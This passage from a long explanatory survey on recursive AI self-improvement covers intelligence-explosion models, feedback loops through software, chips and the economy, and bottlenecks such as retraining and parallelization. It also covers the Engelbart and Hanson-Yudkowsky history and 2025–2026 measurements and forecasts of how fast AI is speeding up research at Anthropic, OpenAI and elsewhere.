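An explosion in this model therefore requires two separate returns to research effort to exceed 1. The figure of 1.07 for efficiency returns comes from comparing two growth rates on a logarithmic scale. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold.

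Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, but it released only the totals. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of its growth to better software. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and he took the spread of task lengths from the 96 tasks in METR's test.

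On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work people still do. Better software alone would shrink the human share by about 69% a year, whereas the model requires only about 28%. The capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

This estimate probably deserves less confidence than the gap suggests. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and nobody knows whether real research has the same mix of short and long tasks. Some work, such as choosing a research direction, has no clear length or pass mark. The capability returns would still be about 1.4 with the least favourable task lengths that Tadepalli considers, and about the same if he instead assumed that tasks cannot replace each other at all. With both assumptions, they fall to about 0.5.

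Tadepalli varied all six inputs in 200,000 simulations. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1, so an explosion occurred. In 37%, capability rose fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7% the reverse happened. In the remaining 7%, neither rose fast enough. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges of the inputs to cover the published evidence.

Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving has by far the largest effect on the result. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

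His sources give widely different values for this rate. The falling price of running openly available models implies that software makes them about 3.2 times as efficient each year, which would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. Another estimate, which counts only gains that don't depend on the size of the training run, is about 9% a year, which would put the returns at 0.1.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so adding the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied could prevent some of the simulated explosions. The model also has no separate role for AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to investigate, and such AI might make an explosion more likely. Because people always keep some tasks in the model, it does not apply to fully automated research.

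### Loops through chips and the economy

AI could also design better chips and earn money to buy more. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises a 2026 paper that combines these effects in one model of the economy. In the model, better software makes AI workers more productive, AI workers help design better hardware, and a larger economy can afford more chips to run AI workers on. Feedback loops that are too weak to cause accelerating growth separately can do so together.

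In their model, growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output. Automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy, including research, would be enough. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, mainly because chip research has suffered much less from diminishing returns than other research.

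The low threshold depends on assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1. Under Amdahl's law, making 13% of the work instantaneous would speed up the whole by only 15%. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption prevents slow human tasks from holding back output, and they consider such bottlenecks important. If σ is below 1, each extra AI worker adds less than the last, and the acceleration fades. They find that automating new tasks fast enough could offset this, but nobody has measured whether automation will be that fast.

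The date of a singularity also depends heavily on how far the economy is past the threshold. Just above it, growth could take many decades to become explosive. In one rough calculation, fully automating software research and automating a little elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years, but this calculation also leaves out bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues note that chip manufacturing and construction run in cycles that take years, which makes hardware loops slow in practice. Better software, by contrast, can be used in research almost immediately.

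### Waiting for the next model to train

A laboratory with enough chips and no need for human researchers would still have to wait for each new model to train, which can take three months or more. Ord's work on generation time explains why such delays matter in theory. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much they would slow an intelligence explosion.

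The note starts from a guess that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to a growth exponent, p, of 1.2. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the laboratory also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, instead of a better model with the same amount. The pace of the whole cycle then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

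Retraining has a larger effect on faster explosions. If one doubling of efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace of software progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings.

Forethought also simulated the period after AI takes over all the research. The table shows how many months the formula takes to reach infinity, depending on the length of the first training run.

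| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. The simulated delay is much larger than 20% because, when the simulation begins, software is already improving about ten times faster than in 2025 but training runs are as long as before. The 20% figure assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up. Retraining would therefore cause the longest delay if full automation arrived suddenly.

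Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter first or laboratories find large improvements that do not require a new model. Laboratories could, for example, make an existing model cheaper to run, give it better tools or train it further. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go.

### How many researchers can work at once

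A laboratory cannot always save time by adding researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots at a factory. However many engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later. They have to find, install and test improvements, and some of this work cannot begin until earlier steps are complete.

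Jones's equation does not include this limit. Its λ allows for duplicated effort, but a large enough workforce can still make progress at any speed. With λ = 0.5, for example, a billion times as many researchers make progress about 32,000 times faster.

Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Effective research effort is then the number of researchers available or the number this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that r = 2, and the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software efficiency, A, doubles.

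- If the number who can usefully work at once also doubles, nothing changes, and p is 1.5.
- If that number rises by only 68%, p is 1.25. There is still an explosion, but it is slower.
- If it rises by only 41%, p is 1 and growth is exponential. Automation may have raised the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

An r well above 1 is therefore not enough to show that an explosion would follow. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce one. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them, but that coordination could become the bigger obstacle if their number rises extremely fast.

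AI research faces two versions of the problem. The first is that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

The other is coordination. According to Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that *The Novelty Bottleneck* also draws on, the communication burden grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a million AI researchers would form about 500 billion. Not every pair would need to talk, but the researchers would need some way to avoid repeating work and to learn from one another's results.

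AI researchers have an advantage in working together, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records of experiments. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but not to remove the limit. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

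In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) criticised "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that experiments on ageing take months or years because cells grow at their own speed, and that even physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepted that AI could speed up science with simulations, but argued that a simulation is faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, so researchers still have to check it against reality.

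Kelly's argument is strong against the idea that a superintelligent machine could cure ageing in a week, but weaker against rapid improvement in AI software, because the experiments are themselves computations. A small training run is a real case of training rather than a simulation of it, and it finishes sooner on faster chips. Kelly's point that simulations leave something out still applies if a small run behaves differently from a large one, so in AI research his objection depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

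### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw these effects as a diagram. Each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it, such as from better algorithms to more capable AI, or from more capable AI to faster research. The strength of an arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%. In their basic models, they multiply the strengths along each loop, then add the products. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating as long as the total is above 1, so the total has the same role as p.

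Suppose, with invented figures, that a 1% improvement in algorithms directly speeds up further discoveries by 0.2%. It also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discoveries by 0.3%, which adds an indirect effect of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. The two effects total 0.8, so growth slows. If AI took over more of the research and the 0.3 rose to 0.5, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate. A bottleneck lowers the total by weakening one of these effects as AI improves.

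The total can therefore rise above 1 for a while and then fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI improves one until it needs almost none, the total needed falls by only about half. Some gains also have a natural limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

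Shortages of human labour, data and computing power could each become a bottleneck, but none has been proven to be one. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to run short after 2028, even if AI improves no faster than it does now. But AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, and AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that a data shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it.

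Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more effective computing power for training. With r at about 1, getting that increase from better algorithms takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

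To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and they believe the gain from each point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

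## People and machines together, and the speed-ups measured so far

People and computers still do AI research together, so a runaway could begin in a human-machine system long before any machine could improve itself alone. Engineers planned a self-improving system of this kind in the early 1960s. AI laboratories now run one, and in 2026 they published figures on how much it speeds up their work.

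### Engelbart's plan for better tools

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, described the loop in a 1962 report for the Stanford Research Institute, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a person and the language, tools and methods they have learned to use as a single system. Engineers could make that system more capable by redesigning much of it.

Engelbart proposed starting with computer programmers, because it is easy to check whether a program works and his own researchers had to write programs. Four to six people would build tools that made them better at programming, especially the kind their research required. Each improvement would help them make the next one, a feedback he called "regenerative".

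His team worked on the plan for years and used its own system for its work. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing working together. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

### Hanson's question and Yudkowsky's answer

In November 2008 Robin Hanson asked why Engelbart's loop had not led to runaway improvement. He imagined a company, UberTool, that develops tools that improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He said Engelbart had come closest to carrying out such a plan. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his posts and Eliezer Yudkowsky's replies.

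Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers would be good for, and he had a skilled team. Yet Hanson observed that the team's tools did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped the team much. A good tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do better.

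Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left the human brain unchanged. A word processor makes it easier to move a paragraph, but the writer still has to think of the argument and cannot observe most of that thinking. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing went into dealing with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Yudkowsky also argued that no software could turn an average user into another Engelbart, because that would probably require rewiring the brain.

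He also pointed out that a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates 1% of the advances it uses and becomes 50% more productive, its progress speeds up by only 0.5%. Productivity gains inside the team lead to further gains, but each is smaller than the last. In his example, a first boost of 50% leads to a second of 10% and a third of 1%, together making the team about 67% more productive. He thought a tool that was itself a mind, and could take over more and more of the world's intellectual work, would be "a different story".

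Engelbart's laboratory is a single case, and it ran short of money, so it can't show how far a better-funded team would have got. Yudkowsky's explanation fits the outcome, but he devised it afterwards and his percentages are invented. It can still be tested, because it implies that the feedback should get stronger as machines take over the thinking that Engelbart's tools left to the brain.

AI laboratories are a good place to look for this, because they use their own AI systems to write software and plan experiments for building the next ones. They still depend on other companies for chips and on their staff to choose what to work on.

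### METR's trials with software developers

A trial by METR showed that people's own reports of whether AI speeds them up can be misleading. Joel Becker and colleagues described the trial in July 2025 in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most developers used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

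The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even after finishing, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

These developers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add, and they spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting the answers. The slowdown is weak evidence about the much better tools of late 2026. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured speed still matters, because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

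METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered both figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. As the tools improved, their effect had become harder to measure, so METR decided to redesign the experiment.

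### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Anthropic gave a much lower estimate of the gain in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

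Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would not have spent that much of an engineer's time on those errors, so it did not gain four years of progress.

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem when it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, by asking about their output on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. The poll was informal, and volunteers chose from a short list of answers. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate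 their gains.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, also notes that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and did not conclude that the risk was small.

Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of self-assessment. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

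Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that engineers have already tuned for years has less room for improvement. The rise from 3 to 52 still shows very rapid improvement at research tasks where every attempt gets a clear score.

Anthropic also had Claude run a research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

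Anthropic also tested Claude on choosing what to try next, which is harder to score. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the first copy or the researcher had the better idea.

For these comparisons, Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20%.

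Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Campbell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

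If AI finished that 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law implies that research would go about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if supervising AI takes a lot of their time. The share's rapid rise is more informative than its level. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading about a quarter of it.

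### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published similar measurements in September 2026. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Until June 2026, OpenAI's coding agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that median use had been close to zero in February and rose most steeply in late July. He guessed that staff had just gained access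 to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure how much AI the staff used, not how much they discovered with it. If every agent had been as good as a human colleague, OpenAI would in effect have had about four times its research staff. But the agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

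OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using the six phases of research in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It lists more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Every category of use grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. This may be partly because the measure counts text, and a decision takes fewer words than a program.

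Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company's supply of computing power had also grown considerably since 2025, so AI was not the only possible cause. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measurements, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to those models in one type of training fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips. This is consistent with computing power limiting research, though it does not measure how strongly it does so.

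### How much uplift would double progress

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model made its employees about four times as productive on average. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take roughly a 40-fold productivity uplift. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, disputes both numbers in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood thinks that a real fourfold uplift would come close to doubling progress, and that Anthropic's actual uplift was probably much smaller.

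Part of the dispute is about the word "uplift", which can mean at least four things:

- how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be equally productive;
- how many times more staff of the same quality the company would need, without AI;
- how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
- what share of the work AI does.

Working four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many staff, because colleagues have to coordinate and some tasks can't start until others end. Comparing with last week's work can give a very high number, because people hand AI jobs they would never have done themselves. Redwood defines uplift as how many times faster people work, and guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's was about 1.55.

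To convert uplift into progress, Redwood assumes that the pace of research is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how many times faster people work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. With L at 4 and C unchanged, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast.

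The result depends heavily on the exponent on L. Redwood considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies Redwood's formula to both ends of that range and to Redwood's best guess, assuming no extra computing power.

| Exponent on L | Progress if people work 1.55 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 40 times as fast | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 21 |
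| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 3.7 |

Redwood warns that the formula may not hold for changes of more than about thirtyfold, so the column for 40 is the least reliable.

This formula gives Anthropic's requirement of 40 if the exponent is about 0.25, slightly below Redwood's range. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, which implies an exponent of a third and a requirement of about 16. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which nobody has measured well.

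Redwood's estimate is easier to check than Anthropic's because only Redwood has shown its working, but its exponents are guesses too. Anthropic may also have been allowing for staff exaggerating their gains, in which case the answers to its poll might have to reach 40 before progress really doubled.

Despite the dispute, both organisations thought AI had less than doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic in spring 2026. Putting Redwood's best guess for uplift into Redwood's own formula gives an increase of about 18%.

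### Faster progress and self-amplifying progress

A laboratory that becomes 1.75 times as fast makes its next discoveries sooner. Progress keeps accelerating only if those discoveries raise its speed again. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, separates the two with a reproduction number, which works much like the average number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

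R = χa/σ

Here a is the amount by which a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, review and deployment, and σ is how much productivity falls because the next improvement is harder to find. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one, and if R is below 1, the effect of each gain dies away.

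Suppose, with invented figures, that a better model could make researchers 15% more productive, but the laboratory gets only 60% of that gain, or 9%, because people can't review the model's work fast enough. If the next improvement is 12% harder, R is 0.75. Faster review could raise the laboratory's share of the gain to 90% and R to about 1.13, with no change in the model. Anthropic has reported that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

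In the paper's simplest model, more chips, money or staff speed up progress without changing R, so a well-resourced laboratory can advance very quickly even with R well below 1. When R is above 1, the speed of amplification is still limited by how long each improvement takes to feed back into research. If R is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many researchers there are.

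The paper simulates AI approaching a fixed limit and measures how long it takes to get from 50% to 80% of the way there. Without feedback, this takes 72 years. Feedback too weak to bring R up to 1 shortens it to 53 years. When R rises slightly above 1 for a while, it takes 12 years, and with the strongest feedback it takes less than six months. R eventually falls again in every case because improvements get harder to find near the limit. These times illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, since the paper finds no direct measurements of a, χ or σ.

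The laboratories' figures are good evidence that AI has made research faster, and some evidence that the feedback is getting stronger, since newer models do more of the research and do it better. They don't measure how much harder the next improvement has become, so they can't show whether R is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues came closest with a rough calculation that put the average feedback since early 2025 below the self-sustaining level.

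Mythos Preview shows why a jump in capability does not settle the question. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the new trend began. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI, but it published no details. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

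Measurements inside one company also miss improvements that pass between companies. The paper shows that R can be below 1 at every laboratory but above 1 for all of them together, if each one's discoveries make the others more productive. In its simulations, three laboratories that shared freely crossed the same interval in 2.8 years, while three that worked mostly in secret took 6.1 years, even though the open group put in 20% less effort.

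Hanson's large community of tool builders could therefore sustain runaway growth that no single UberTool could. Engelbart's mouse took many years to reach most offices, but a new coding model can be available to every laboratory on the day it is released.

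## How large a speed-up the evidence allows

If AI progress became a billion times faster, each second would produce roughly 32 years of progress at the old pace. According to the AI laboratories' figures for spring 2026, the real speed-up is less than twofold. Kurzweil's figure of a billion is much larger mainly because he was measuring something different.

### Kurzweil's calculation

The calculation can be pieced together from AI Impacts' reconstruction and from the appendix to Kurzweil's book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, which gives his figure for a single brain:

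1. A human brain does about 10^16 calculations per second.
2. All living people together do about 10^26, if we round their number up to ten billion.
3. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy a computer that also does 10^26 calculations per second.
4. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
5. The computers made in one year will therefore do 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains.

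The billion is a trillion dollars divided by $1,000. It also depends on how closely a computer has to imitate the brain. The appendix estimates that simulating every connection between neurons would take about 10^19 calculations per second, which would reduce the billion to a million.

AI Impacts asks why Kurzweil places the singularity as late as 2045. He estimated that a year's production of computers would already match all human brains in the early 2030s, which might be disruptive enough. AI Impacts also notes that he gives no comparable timetable for software, although he considered it even more critical than hardware.

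If annual production of computing power rises a billion-fold between about 2032 and 2045, as in this calculation, it doubles roughly every five months. That would be very fast growth, but we can't infer from it how quickly researchers would find new ideas.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a separate claim by Kurzweil, that the 21st century would bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" instead of 100, an average of 200 years per calendar year. If the pace was normal in 2000 and rises by a constant percentage each year, it would have to double about every nine and a half years to reach that total. In 2045, the year to which his billion figure applies, progress would be about 27 times as fast as in 2000.

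### Felten on the effects of faster computers

In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten compared the singularity with the effects of past growth in computing power. In the CITP post that discussed chess ratings, he wrote that computing power had grown by 60% a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement. This was "a big deal", but it did not fundamentally change human existence. Each doubling can help find drugs or evaluate treatments, for example, yet health improves slowly.

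Growth of 60% a year takes about 49 years to produce a ten-billion-fold gain. In the same time, output per person growing at 1.7% a year, the long-run American average, rises to about 2.3 times its starting level. Kurzweil has since given a larger figure, saying that a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939 (*Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements).

Felten's comparison is a good reason not to use the total number of computations to measure how much the world will change. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because an explosion only requires gains to feed back into AI research, where computing power is a direct input. The same growth in computing also made today's language models possible, most of which appeared after he wrote.

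Felten also suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess, with the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of a machine's intelligence. Suppose one machine scores 10 on some scale and another scores 10 billion. The second is a billion times as intelligent, but the logarithm of its score is only ten times as large, so it would improve only ten times as fast in absolute terms. Felten found diminishing returns of this kind very plausible, though he said nobody could be sure.

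### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside measurement of the current pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results and its computing and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

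The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even a doubling would be a large effect. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

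- AI systems improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
- Finding better algorithms takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they would have to work about four to nine times as fast.
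- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need a further speed-up just to keep the pace, so Cotra guesses that the total is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's guess. But self-reports have been badly wrong before, and Cotra's exponent of one half is an assumption. If experiments matter more than researchers, the same doubling would require a much larger speed-up.

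### Projections for a fully automated laboratory

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how far AI could accelerate its own progress once it does all AI research. They put the chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in under a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from hardware and software combined.

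Their simulations needed an estimate of how much software could improve before reaching its limits. Davidson interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become, and called the resulting estimates "especially speculative". In an online discussion of the paper, he agreed that a much wider range would be fair and would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

A sceptic can answer that distant limits matter only if progress accelerates. If a fixed stock of chips keeps the returns to research effort below 1, progress slows long before software reaches its limits.

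Chan and colleagues projected a tenfold pace within about a year and a half of full automation. They started from the estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. With their average values for the returns, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before:

4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + … ≈ 17 months for nine doublings

By then software would be about 500 times as efficient, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the doublings kept shortening in the same way, infinitely many would fit into less than 19 months. This hyperbola would reach infinity within two months of the tenfold pace, so the formula must fail soon after that point, or before it.

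The result reverses if computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill roughly guess. With the chips fixed, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take more than 23 years. Chan and colleagues also note that researchers have tested this type of equation on technologies growing by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than in an intelligence explosion.

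### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

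All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Extending recent trends in a few measures of AI's research ability gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The main model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The median is later if the simulations must also put AI's effect in May 2026 at only 1.2.

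The forecasts depend heavily on the current speed-up, which few people can check. A simple extrapolation from two uncertain points illustrates this, though it is not a serious forecast. If the pace rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the extra progress due to AI grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. Two more increases by the same factor would give a pace of almost 10 by November 2027. But if the true acceleration at Anthropic is METR's lower figure of 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, the pace today is about 1.3, and the same method gives less than 2 by then.

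The group's past revisions to its forecasts are another reason for caution. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Large revisions are reasonable when the evidence changes, but these make it hard to rely much on any particular date.

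The table puts the estimates into one unit, years of progress at the earlier pace per calendar year.

| Estimate | Years of progress per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic in October 2026 | About 2 | Test results reflect real ability |
| Lifland and colleagues, the effect of AI alone | 1.7 | AI causes most of the acceleration METR found |
| Davidson and Houlden, full automation | Over 3 (60% chance); over 10 (20% chance) | Software can still improve a great deal |
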